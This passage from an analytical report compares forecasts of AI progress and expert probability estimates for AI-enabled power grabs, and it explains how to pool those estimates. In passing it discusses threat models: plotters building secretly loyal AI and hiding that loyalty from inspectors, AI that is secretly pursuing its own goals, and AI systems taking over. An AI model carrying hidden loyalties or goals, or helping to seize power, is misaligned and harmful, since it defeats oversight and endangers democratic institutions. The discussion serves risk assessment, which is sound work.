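Over all 38 questions, experts on their own subjects and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard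 deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat "no change" but not the trend. (Metaculus had reported better results for its own site, where the combined forecasts about AI clearly beat naive baselines.)

The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The tournament's organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. Scores on 38 questions, on subjects ranging from hydrogen prices to nuclear weapons, may be too noisy a measure of judgment about AI, or judging extinction may take a different skill. Either way, the scores don't help to choose between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%.

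More of the questions resolve in 2030. For example, experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and superforecasters gave 1%.

### Scored forecasts for 2025 and 2026

People who follow AI closely have done better with one-year forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who answered a survey by the website AI Digest around the start of 2025. The respondents were not a representative sample. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad.

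| Quantity at the end of 2025 | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, hacking | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
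| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

(Some people answered after OpenAI had announced a model called o3, which had already raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-bench score to 72%.)

The benchmark forecasts were good, with one clear miss on hacking. Forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory were worse, with forecasters overestimating some effects and underestimating others. As in the tournament, forecasters' accuracy had little to do with their broader views of AI. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later.

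The participants also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. Their median estimates were 60% for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping to make biological and similar weapons. All three ratings rose, so the medians have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time, but three questions are too few to judge anyone by. A fourth question, about persuasion, is more instructive for a panel on power grabs. Persuasion is one of the abilities that could help someone take power, but the question never resolved because OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework in April 2025. If organisers base a question on a company's own ratings, the company can prevent it from resolving by dropping the rating.

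*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced LEAP, a monthly survey of 339 experts. AI progress has already outpaced some of its forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts from late 2025 for the hardest problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure soon after the survey closed, although a commenter pointed out that this meant solving only five of 15 problems.

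The panel was closer in spring 2026, when it forecast the length, in human experts' working time, of software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. A model from Anthropic scored 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

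### The Millennium Prize forecast

The forecasts were furthest off on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. AI researchers had expected a longer wait. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, cited in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), the median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem.

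The forecasters' written reasons show how careful people got this wrong. Many of those who gave low probabilities started from the base rate, as good forecasters should: mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Those who gave high probabilities mostly ignored the base rate or said AI had changed the situation. They pointed to the Olympiad gold medals and to the head of Google DeepMind's statement that his company was close to solving one of the problems. The base rate measured how fast human mathematicians worked, so it stopped being relevant once AI was doing the mathematics. The record of past coups could become a poor guide to future ones for the same reason if AI does the work of soldiers. Still, people claim that AI has changed the situation in many fields, and this example is memorable because the claim was right.

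Some of the low forecasts may still be scored as correct even if the forecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. The prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, and many respondents said this delay made the 2027 date almost impossible whatever AI achieved.

### Who was too slow

Todd, a writer on AI and LEAP panellist, compared many forecasts with about 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for the next six months usually took six to 18 months. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had already reached $100 billion in July. Todd also underestimated progress. He gave a 7% chance of a Millennium Prize problem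 being solved by the end of 2027, and expected a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, but the actual score was 94% by September.

One person chose these forecasts, and many of them depend on the same trend, so they provide much less evidence than you might expect from their number. There is also an important exception to the pattern, since most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

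Events seem to have changed minds more than arguments did. LEAP panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap. The superforecasters now expect some milestones sooner than the experts do. Their median date for AI that can do eight-hour software tasks is 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. But a high impact rating doesn't imply danger, and the two groups could agree completely about AI's future capabilities while still disagreeing about how people will use them.

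### From capabilities to power

AI forecasters have shown some skill, though with mixed results, at predicting when AI will be able to do particular things. They had good data for this, because benchmarks produce new scores every few months and extrapolating the trend works well. Nobody has similar data on how courts respond when a president gives AI systems unlawful orders, or on how often officers refuse to serve beside machines that obey one person.

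The few scored forecasts about society's reactions are discouraging because people expected stronger reactions than they got. Participants in the 2025 survey expected about three times as much public concern about technology as there was. Some of them also underestimated AI hacking scores, partly because they thought companies would avoid publishing high scores for fear of scrutiny. A panel that made the same mistake about power grabs would overestimate resistance and give too low a probability. But two examples are too few to establish a bias, and neither involves a government, an army or a court.

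Forecasters who expect slow adoption have a reasonable argument. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. Self-driving cars, for example, have to spread from city to city and satisfy one regulator after another. Slow adoption is consistent with the lack of a large effect on GDP. The argument is less reassuring about a power grab, because the plotters may already run the government or company whose permission they would need.

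A simple calculation shows how much the untested part matters. Suppose that once AI is capable enough, a country has a 2% chance of a power grab each year. The chance of a power grab by 2040 is then about 10% if AI reaches that level in 2035, and about 18% if it does so in 2030. If courts and soldiers would resist so well that the yearly chance is only 0.02%, those figures fall to 0.1% and 0.2%. A five-year error about when AI becomes capable enough therefore changes the result by a factor of about two, while the choice between the two assumptions about resistance changes it by a factor of nearly a hundred.

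## Surveys that put numbers on AI-enabled concentration of power

Two expert panels and a few individuals have recently published probabilities for how far AI might concentrate power. Their headline figures run from 10% to 25%, but they refer to very different events, so the similar numbers don't show agreement. One event's definition counts large financial losses, for example, while another's requires that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future.

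### The 18% for "power centralization"

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi with 272 experts from 37 countries. To qualify, an expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

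The team asked about 24 kinds of AI risk. For each one, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. For power centralization, the average probability of catastrophic harm was 18.0% if governments and organisations add no new AI safeguards, and 11% if they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk.

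The experts saw a definition of power centralization that covered any AI-driven concentration of power and resources leading to unequal benefits and more inequality. A few companies that legally took most of the profits from AI would meet this definition even if nobody seized a state, so the 18% is not the probability of a power grab.

"Catastrophic" is just as broad. The team's scale describes each level of harm in ten areas, including deaths, financial loss and democratic norms, and some power grabs fall below the top level:

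| Possible outcome by 2030 | Power grab? | Level on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| A president uses AI to take over one country but could later be removed | Yes | Severe ("authoritarian takeover") |
| A ruler uses AI to make a dictatorship permanent | Yes | Catastrophic ("authoritarian lock-in") |
| The dominance of a few AI companies causes $5 billion in losses | No | Severe |
| The dominance of a few AI companies causes $200 billion in losses | No | Catastrophic |

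(The president's takeover could still reach the top level in another area, for instance if it killed more than a million people or created a total surveillance state.)

The catastrophic level starts at a loss of $100 billion, which is small relative to the world economy. A monopoly that overcharged a billion users by $20 a year for five years would reach it. The scale also calls this level "economic collapse", so an expert might count the monopoly because of the dollar figure or exclude it because of the description.

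Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, and that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the one million deaths placed at the same level.

An expert's answer could therefore be much higher or lower than their probability of a power grab. Suppose one expert sees a 3% chance of a power grab somewhere, a 1% chance of one that becomes permanent, and a 15% chance of huge financial losses without any power grab. This expert should answer about 16%. A second expert sees a 20% chance of a power grab, but only a 2% chance of a permanent one and a 3% chance of the financial losses. This expert should answer about 5%, despite considering a power grab far more likely than the first expert does.

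### Who gave the 18%

Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. Of the 272 experts, 80 claimed expertise in power centralization, so the figure for that risk comes from at most 80 people.

The 95% interval around the 18%, from 12.1% to 24.8%, reflects the spread of the panel's answers and is of little use for judging the future. The team calculated it by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new panels at random from the existing answers and seeing how much the average changes. A wide interval suggests that the experts disagreed. If all 80 experts answered, the interval implies a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points. Since no answer can be below 0%, some experts must have answered more than 60%.

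The typical answer was therefore probably well below 18%. If 64 experts had said 4% and 16 had said 74%, for instance, the average would be 18% and the spread about right, but the median would be 4%. The real answers were surely more varied. A government would still want to know whether most specialists think the risk is about 18%, or whether a worried minority has raised the average.

The 18.0% also doesn't show how much the experts changed their answers between rounds. In the later rounds they saw charts of everyone's answers, other experts' anonymous comments and AI-written summaries of those comments. To save time, the organisers filled in each person's earlier answers in advance. This made changing nothing the easiest choice for everyone, whereas in a classic Delphi dissenters have to do extra work. The team has put its data online, so other researchers can look for signs that the pre-filled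 answers discouraged changes.

The survey form may have raised the lowest answers. Even with mitigations, experts gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophic harm within five years, including exposure to toxic content and the difficulty of explaining AI decisions. Splitting 100% equally among the form's five levels gives each level 20%. An expert who thought a catastrophe impossible, but moved a quarter of the way from 0% toward an equal split, would answer 5%. A pull toward 20% has little effect on an average of 18%, but it would hide the difference between experts who think the risk is small and those who think it is practically zero.

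Saeri and colleagues list other reasons for caution. Their panellists are specialists in AI risk with no known forecasting record, people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues, and each person rated the risks they had chosen to work on. The experts also disagreed more about risks with no historical base rate, including power centralization. The team says the percentages summarize what experts believe and shouldn't be read as calibrated frequencies.

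They add that the panel's judgments are broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". This is weak reassurance, because 1.8% is within an order of magnitude of 18%, and a government might ignore a 1.8% risk but act on an 18% one.

The drop from 18% to 11% is somewhat easier to interpret, because the same people answered both versions. They evidently think ordinary safeguards would help but leave most of the risk in place. One of them argued that power centralization is hard to reduce because the organisations that develop AI are also the best placed to capture its benefits. But the organisers described the safeguards in a single sentence, to avoid steering the answers, so the experts may have imagined very different measures, such as a transparency law or the break-up of the largest companies.

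### Authoritarian states among the largest economies

LEAP, the monthly survey of AI experts, has come closer to asking about political power. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports on its ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. One question was how many of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian by 2040. China and Russia are at present, and the other eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada.

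The panel answered assuming rapid AI progress, meaning that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Under that assumption, the median expert gave about a 25% chance of at least four authoritarian states in the top ten, which would require two of the eight democracies to fall. The median expert gave a 5% chance of five or more.

A country counts as authoritarian if it scores 4 or less on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which rates countries from 0 to 10 on 60 questions about elections, civil liberties, the working of government, participation and political culture. That threshold is low enough that, in the 2024 edition, Hungary still counted as a flawed democracy and Turkey as a "hybrid regime", one step above authoritarian. The United States scored just under 8, so its score would have to fall by about half. A leader who used AI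 to win every election and prosecute opponents, but left some newspapers and courts alone, might never push a country's score down to 4.

The forecast could also come true without AI causing anything, because its assumption is only about how capable AI becomes. For example, two of the eight democracies could fall to leaders who used ordinary methods, such as packing the courts and intimidating journalists. An AI-enabled coup in Brazil wouldn't count, because Brazil isn't one of the eight, and neither would a coup in just one of them.

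These forecasts don't show how much rapid AI progress adds to the risk. The 25% figure is the probability of four or more authoritarian states if progress is rapid. The forecast without that assumption is for the number of such states, which the median expert and the median superforecaster both expected to stay at roughly two. An expert whose middle estimate is two could still see a 10% or even a 40% chance of four or more. Isolating AI's contribution would require the probability of four or more both with and without the assumption.

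The panellists' written reasons do suggest they thought AI would matter. Those who expected more authoritarian states argued that rapid AI progress strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression. They also thought it widens the range of possible political outcomes, and that most of the added probability falls on the less democratic ones.

If the medians are read as one expert's beliefs, they imply an average risk of at least about 7% per country. They give a 20% chance that exactly two of the eight democracies fall and a 5% chance that three or more do, so the expected number is at least 0.2 × 2 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.55, or about 7% of eight. If the countries' risks were independent and equal, each would need a risk of about 12% to produce the 25% chance that two or more fall. The chance of three or more would then be 6%, close to the panel's 5%. But the same assumptions imply a 64% chance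 that at least one falls, which many experts would probably reject. If democracies tend to fall together, because they copy each other or use the same AI systems, the risk for each can be nearer to 7%.

It is also unclear how much these experts know about the subject. At launch, LEAP's experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Some of the policy researchers may study democracy, but the institute had no category for specialists in coups or democratic breakdown.

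### A share of votes reported as a probability

To turn the 25% into an overall probability, one has to multiply it by the chance of rapid AI progress and add the risk from slower scenarios. LEAP seemed to offer a figure for the chance of rapid progress. Its first results, published in 2025, stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a rapid scenario by 2030 and a 28% chance of a slow one. Multiplying 25% by 23% gives about 6%.

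But the 23% is a forecast of a vote share, not a probability. The organisers had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. Critics on an online forum pointed out that a forecast of vote shares can't simply be read as a forecast of who wins. Someone who expects a candidate to get 40% of the vote in a two-person race may be 99% sure that the candidate will lose. In November 2025 the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario.

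The two numbers would be the same if panellists were sure that the 2030 vote would be unanimous. An expert who saw a 23% chance of "rapid" winning could then reasonably give 23% as the expected share. With three scenarios and several hundred opinionated experts, a unanimous vote is unlikely. The critics also noticed that the original wording left out the phrase about the closest match. A world could resemble the rapid scenario more than the other two without containing most of what it describes, such as AI that does years of research in days.

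The institute deserves credit for fixing the error within weeks, and the organisers had a sensible reason to ask about votes, since a scenario made up of many separate claims has no obvious resolution criterion. The same confusion could easily arise elsewhere. In the Delphi, for example, 23.5% of all the experts put power centralization among their three greatest concerns, a larger share than for any other risk except weapons and cyberattacks. Someone in a hurry could report that share of experts as a 23.5% risk.

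### Davidson's 10%

The few people who have directly estimated the probability of an AI-enabled power grab did so individually. In the AXRP interview, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, but he called the figure "very made up" and gave no time frame. He gave roughly the same probability to AI systems themselves taking over.

He reasoned that some of the necessary conditions are likely. A very small number of companies will probably develop superintelligent AI, few effective checks constrain their chief executives, and those executives will probably want somewhat more power than they have. Other steps are less likely. An executive may balk at something as flagrant as building secretly loyal AI, or the world may impose checks first. The plan may also fail for technical reasons, since the plotters would have to hide the loyalty from military inspectors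 and be sure that their AI wasn't secretly pursuing its own goals. He suggested thinking of two such steps with a 40% chance each.

Two steps at 40% each multiply to 16%, so the other conditions would need a joint probability of about 60% to bring the total down to 10%. Davidson then noticed that his estimate might be too low, because a coup could come from a company or from the head of state, and perhaps he should add the two probabilities. If the two routes were independent and each had a 10% chance, the total would be 19%. Davidson didn't give a new figure. A facilitator in an IDEA workshop would have asked him to write down each route separately.

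Another version of the estimate has a deadline but no country. The episode description for The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* (2025) attributes to Davidson an "estimated 10% likelihood over the next 30 years". The podcast was rebroadcasting an interview by the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk. The original, *How AI could help overthrow governments with Tom Davidson*, lists a chapter on his estimates for the next 5 and 30 years. The country and the deadline come from different interviews, so they don't support a combined estimate of "a 10% chance of a coup in the United States within 30 years".

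The risk varies greatly by country. Davidson told AXRP that fairly autocratic states, such as China and Russia, are at very large risk of an AI-enabled power grab because their leaders have already completed at least half of the steps. His probability of a power grab somewhere in the world must therefore be well above 10%.

### The 23% for rule by fewer than 25 people

The most detailed individual estimate is in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a November post by the pseudonymous author nonplus (2026). It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers have solved the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend.

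The author estimates each route separately. Most of the risk involves a head of government, and the two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company total about 8%, because the author thinks a government would notice a domestic company gaining too much power and could step in.

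Not all of the 23% is a power grab in the ordinary sense. An autocrat who already rules a country and wins the AI race might not need a coup at home. Conversely, a power grab in a small country would be very bad for its people without giving anyone control over humanity's future. The post also assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved. Both assumptions make a takeover by a few people easier, since an AI system that ignores its owners can't give them power. Someone who puts the chance of superintelligence this century at 80%, and the chance that alignment is then solved at 60%, would get an overall estimate of about 11% (23% × 80% × 60%).

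nonplus is open about where the numbers come from. They mix gut estimates with a simple model, and the inputs to the model are more gut estimates. Listing routes has the advantage that a critic can dispute one without rejecting the rest. But listing the ways an event could happen also tends to raise its probability, as the experiments on unpacking showed, and an author working alone has nobody to ask for a matching list of obstacles.

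The post first appeared in the newsletter of Forethought, the research institute where Davidson works. Its figure and Davidson's probably rest on many of the same arguments, so they shouldn't count as two independent opinions.

### Surveys that ask for ratings

Two better-known surveys touch on the subject but don't produce a probability. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asks foreign-policy experts each year to rate possible crises and conflicts by their likelihood over the next twelve months and their effect on US interests. The experts can rate likelihood as low, moderate or high. "Low" covers everything from improbable to highly unlikely, so even if the council added an AI-enabled coup to its list, the answers wouldn't show whether experts thought the risk was 10% or 0.01%.

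*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, included a question about how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. Among respondents, 73% thought substantial or extreme concern was warranted about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, the scenario closest to a power grab. This shows that the worry is common among AI researchers, but not how likely they think the scenario is, since a respondent could be extremely concerned about something with a 2% chance of happening. The scenario is also about rulers who already hold power rather than people seizing it.

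### The estimates side by side

The table also includes the 8% from Bright Line Watch's July 2026 survey, which concerned the American political system and didn't mention AI.

| Source | Who answered | Event | Deadline and assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Up to 80 specialists in a Delphi | Catastrophic harm from power centralization, including unequal benefits | September 2030, no new AI safeguards | 18% (mean) |
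| Saeri and colleagues | The same people | The same harm | September 2030, pragmatic safeguards | 11% (mean) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | LEAP's AI experts | At least two of eight large democracies become authoritarian | 2040, rapid AI progress | About 25% (median) |
| Bright Line Watch | 568 political scientists | Americans can't vote out their rulers, who face no real checks | 2032, no assumption about AI | 8% (mean) |
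| AXRP | Davidson | AI-enabled coup in the United States | No deadline | 10% |
| The Cognitive Revolution | Davidson | AI-enabled coup, no country named | 30 years | 10% |
| nonplus | One author | Fewer than 25 people control the future | Superintelligence this century, alignment solved | 23% |

No two rows from different people describe the same event, so averaging the last column would be meaningless. Even the similar numbers aren't evidence of agreement. If the 18% five-year risk continued at the same rate, it would reach about 70% over 30 years, seven times Davidson's figure.

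### Differences of question and differences of belief

The clearest evidence of how a question's assumptions affect estimates comes from people who answered two versions of it. The assumption about safeguards changed the Delphi panel's figure by a factor of 1.6. The assumption about AI progress had a much larger effect in another part of LEAP's ninth wave. The median expert there put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

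Comparing separate groups' answers to the same question shows how much their beliefs differ. LEAP's panels also estimated the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public, a twofold difference between the highest and lowest. Beliefs about extreme events can differ far more. In the persuasion tournament, AI experts and superforecasters gave extinction probabilities that differed by a factor of eight.

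By this standard, most of the gap between Davidson's 10% and the 23% from nonplus could come from differences in the questions, and the two may hardly disagree. Removing the two assumptions can bring 23% down to about 11%, as in the example above, although the questions still cover different geographic areas.

The gap between the two expert panels is harder to explain that way. LEAP's experts thought that if the event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage happens, there is a one-in-four chance of it happening by 2031. Multiplying by 62% gives about 16%. The Delphi panel gave a 21.5% probability to catastrophic harm by 2030 from "dangerous capabilities" alone, one of its 24 risks. Its threshold for deaths was a million, so the Delphi experts gave a higher probability to what looks like a much worse outcome in less time.

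The wording may account for part of the gap, because the Delphi scale also includes harms without deaths or financial losses, such as the loss of democracy, and damage that builds up slowly is hard to call an event. But much of the gap probably comes from differences in the respondents and the answer format. The Delphi recruited specialists in AI risk and gave them five boxes to fill in, while LEAP draws on a wider group that includes economists and computer scientists. LEAP's experts would probably have given power centralization less than 18% on the Delphi's scale.

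The political scientists' 8% may also reflect a difference in belief. LEAP's experts were forecasting over a period eight years longer and were told to assume extremely capable AI, both of which should raise the risk. Yet their forecast is consistent with an average of as little as 7% per country. They may think the United States is in more danger than the other seven countries, or that its rulers could escape all real checks without the index falling to 4. Or the political scientists may be more pessimistic, as they were in Little's study of their earlier forecasts.

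No structured panel seems to have published a probability for an AI-enabled coup. The Delphi included a related category but combined it with inequality, because the team took its 24 categories from an existing list and thought finer ones would be too much work for the experts. The questions in LEAP left out the cause, and those in Bright Line Watch left out AI. The only direct estimates come from individuals. The most prominent is from one of the researchers who developed the idea, who gave it in answer to an interviewer's question and warned that he had made it up.

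## Combining the judgments of political scientists and AI researchers

A panel that estimated the probability of an AI-enabled coup would still have to turn its members' answers into something a government could use. Those answers would probably differ by a factor of ten or more, and the result would then depend heavily on the pooling rule (the formula that combines several probabilities into one). The panel would also need both AI researchers and political scientists, because neither group knows the whole subject.

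### Mean, median and geometric mean of odds

Suppose five experts put the chance of a power grab in some country by 2040 at 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 10% and 30%. The mean of their estimates is about 8.5%, and the median is 2%.

The geometric mean of odds takes a little more work. A probability *p* has odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), so 10% has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Multiply all the experts' odds together and take the *n*th root:

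*o* = [*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁) × … × *p*ₙ/(1 − *p*ₙ)]^(1/*n*).

Then turn the pooled odds back into a probability with *o*/(1 + *o*). The pooled odds here are 0.0218, which gives 2.1%. (Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same result, so people also call this rule the mean of log odds.)

The last two rules nearly agree in this example, but they react differently when one expert changes an answer:

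| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 8.5% | 2% | 2.1% |
| Highest answer rises from 30% to 60% | 14.5% | 2% | 2.7% |
| Lowest answer falls from 0.1% to 0.001% | 8.5% | 2% | 0.9% |

The mean depends mostly on the most worried expert, whose answer accounts for 70% of the original 8.5%. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to very small answers, and a single answer of zero makes the result zero. This is a serious weakness for this subject because the tiny probabilities people give depend heavily on the response format. The median stays the same under both changes, even if they reflect real knowledge.

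The right rule depends on why the experts disagree. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who say 1% and 10%. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%, and the mean of the probabilities gives 5.5%. If exactly one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be, the answer has to be half of 1% plus half of 10%, which is 5.5%. Experts on power grabs may well disagree in this way. One might think that plotters will always need soldiers' cooperation and another that they won't, and the truth is unlikely to lie halfway between.

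The geometric mean of odds makes more sense than the arithmetic mean of probabilities when the experts share a theory but have different evidence. If news doubles every expert's odds, it also doubles the pooled odds under the geometric mean, but generally not under the arithmetic mean.

### Extremising and the tournament data

Extremising, which the Good Judgment Project used, pushes a pooled probability away from 50% by raising its odds to a power *d* greater than 1. With *d* = 1.5, the panel's 2.1% becomes 0.32%.

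Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why moving a combined forecast away from 50% can improve it. The first reason is that random errors near the ends of the scale are lopsided. Someone who means 2% can easily write a number ten points too high but not one ten points too low. These errors pull the mean towards 50%, but not the median, and arguably not the mean of log odds. The second, more familiar reason is that forecasters hedge because each has only part of the information, which affects all three ways of combining forecasts.

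Forecasting tournaments support this. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, used forecasts from more than 1,300 experts on 69 geopolitical events, and their formula, which has one adjustable parameter, beat several widely used rules. Sevilla (2021), in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, compared rules on 899 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus:

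| Rule | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always answering 36%, the share that resolved "yes" | 0.230 |
| Mean | 0.138 |
| Median | 0.134 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 |
| Geometric mean of odds, pushed away from 50% | 0.126 |
| Geometric mean of odds, pushed away from 36% | 0.120 |

Sevilla chose in hindsight how strongly to push forecasts away from 50%, which makes the method look better than it is. For the last row, the strength came from a theoretical result by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden, but the 36% was still chosen in hindsight. The rules are probably ranked correctly for questions like these, but the differences between them are small compared with the gain from asking a crowd at all.

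### Why this may fail for rare events

More than a third of the Metaculus events happened, so the comparison is little evidence of accuracy on events with a 2% chance. The Brier score is also insensitive to errors at such low probabilities. If the true chance is 2.1%, answering 8.5% worsens the expected score by only 0.004.

Extremising has a worse problem. As *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* points out, the push should really be away from a prior probability, meaning what people would have said before looking at any particular evidence. For many tournament questions this is close enough to 50% not to matter much. For a power grab it matters enormously. If *M* is the experts' mean log odds and *B* is the log odds of the prior, the extremised log odds are

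*B* + *d*(*M* − *B*).

With *d* = 1.5, the same five answers give these results:

| Prior probability | Extremised answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.32% |
| 2% | 2.2% |
| 0.1% | 9.2% |

The organisers could get a figure 29 times higher by changing only the prior, and there is no record of past power grabs on which to base that choice.

The strength of the push is just as hard to choose, because it depends on how much of the experts' information overlaps. Suppose five experts all start at 1%, and each then finds evidence that doubles the odds, so they all say 2%. If they found five separate pieces of evidence, the odds should double five times, to a probability of about 24%. If they all read the same report, the right answer is 2%. Pushing their 2% away from 50% with *d* = 1.5 would give 0.3%, which is too low in both cases.

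One of the two researchers who proved the theoretical result similarly suspected, in a comment on Sevilla's post, that closer agreement among forecasters calls for less extremising because they probably know the same things. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* shows that extremising slightly is more likely to help than to harm when forecasters have different amounts of information, but that improvement isn't guaranteed. Delphi and IDEA panels deliberately share information, and most people who study AI-enabled power grabs have read the same few papers. A panel on power grabs should therefore not extremise its answer.

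Shared sources also limit what a large panel can achieve. If every expert's error has the same variance and any two errors have a correlation of *r*, then *n* experts are worth about

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 20 experts are worth three independent ones, and 40 are worth 3.1. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that simple averaging of geopolitical forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise. It does very little about a mistake that everyone makes.

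### Dividing the question between the two groups

Asking both AI researchers and political scientists for the probability of a power grab makes each group guess about the other's subject. An AI researcher may have no idea how often generals refuse orders, and a scholar of coups may have no idea whether AI will be able to run an army's logistics by 2035. A pooling rule nonetheless treats them as answering the same question with roughly comparable knowledge.

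The organisers could instead split the probability into three factors:

P(the capability arrives) × P(someone attempts a seizure, given the capability) × P(institutions fail to stop it, given the attempt).

AI researchers would estimate the first factor and political scientists the other two. If the AI researchers say 0.4 and the political scientists say 0.1 and 0.2, the combined estimate is 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.8%. The closest precedent seems to be a formula by Wisakanto and colleagues that Murray and colleagues cite in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. It multiplies the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it and the chance that harm follows. Wisakanto and colleagues use it to place risks in bands that each span orders of magnitude, not to produce precise probabilities.

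That caution is sensible, because errors multiply too. If all three factors are too high by a factor of two, the true answer is 0.1%, and if all three are too low by a factor of two, it is 6.4%. Errors in different directions partly cancel. If each factor is independently as likely to be double its true value as half of it, there is a 75% chance that the answer is off by only a factor of two.

The two groups' track records suggest that their errors might partly cancel. AI experts have mostly underestimated AI progress, whereas political scientists' probabilities for bad events in American politics were about twice as high as they should have been. If the true factors were 0.8, 0.05 and 0.1, the answer would be 0.4%, half the panel's figure. But the errors can't be relied on to cancel, because the political scientists' record comes from ordinary politics, and they might well underestimate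 what a president could do with an army that never refuses an order. Splitting an event into steps also tends to lower the estimate, although three steps should do this less than six.

Political scientists can't estimate their two factors until somebody tells them what "the capability" is. A single threshold, such as "AI that can replace most soldiers", is easy to explain but hides important differences. Suppose the AI researchers' 40% consists of a 30% chance of AI that can only plan and spy for the plotters and a 10% chance of AI that can also replace most soldiers:

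| Capability by 2040 | Chance it arrives | Attempt, given the capability | Success, given an attempt | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI plans and spies | 30% | 8% | 10% | 0.24% |
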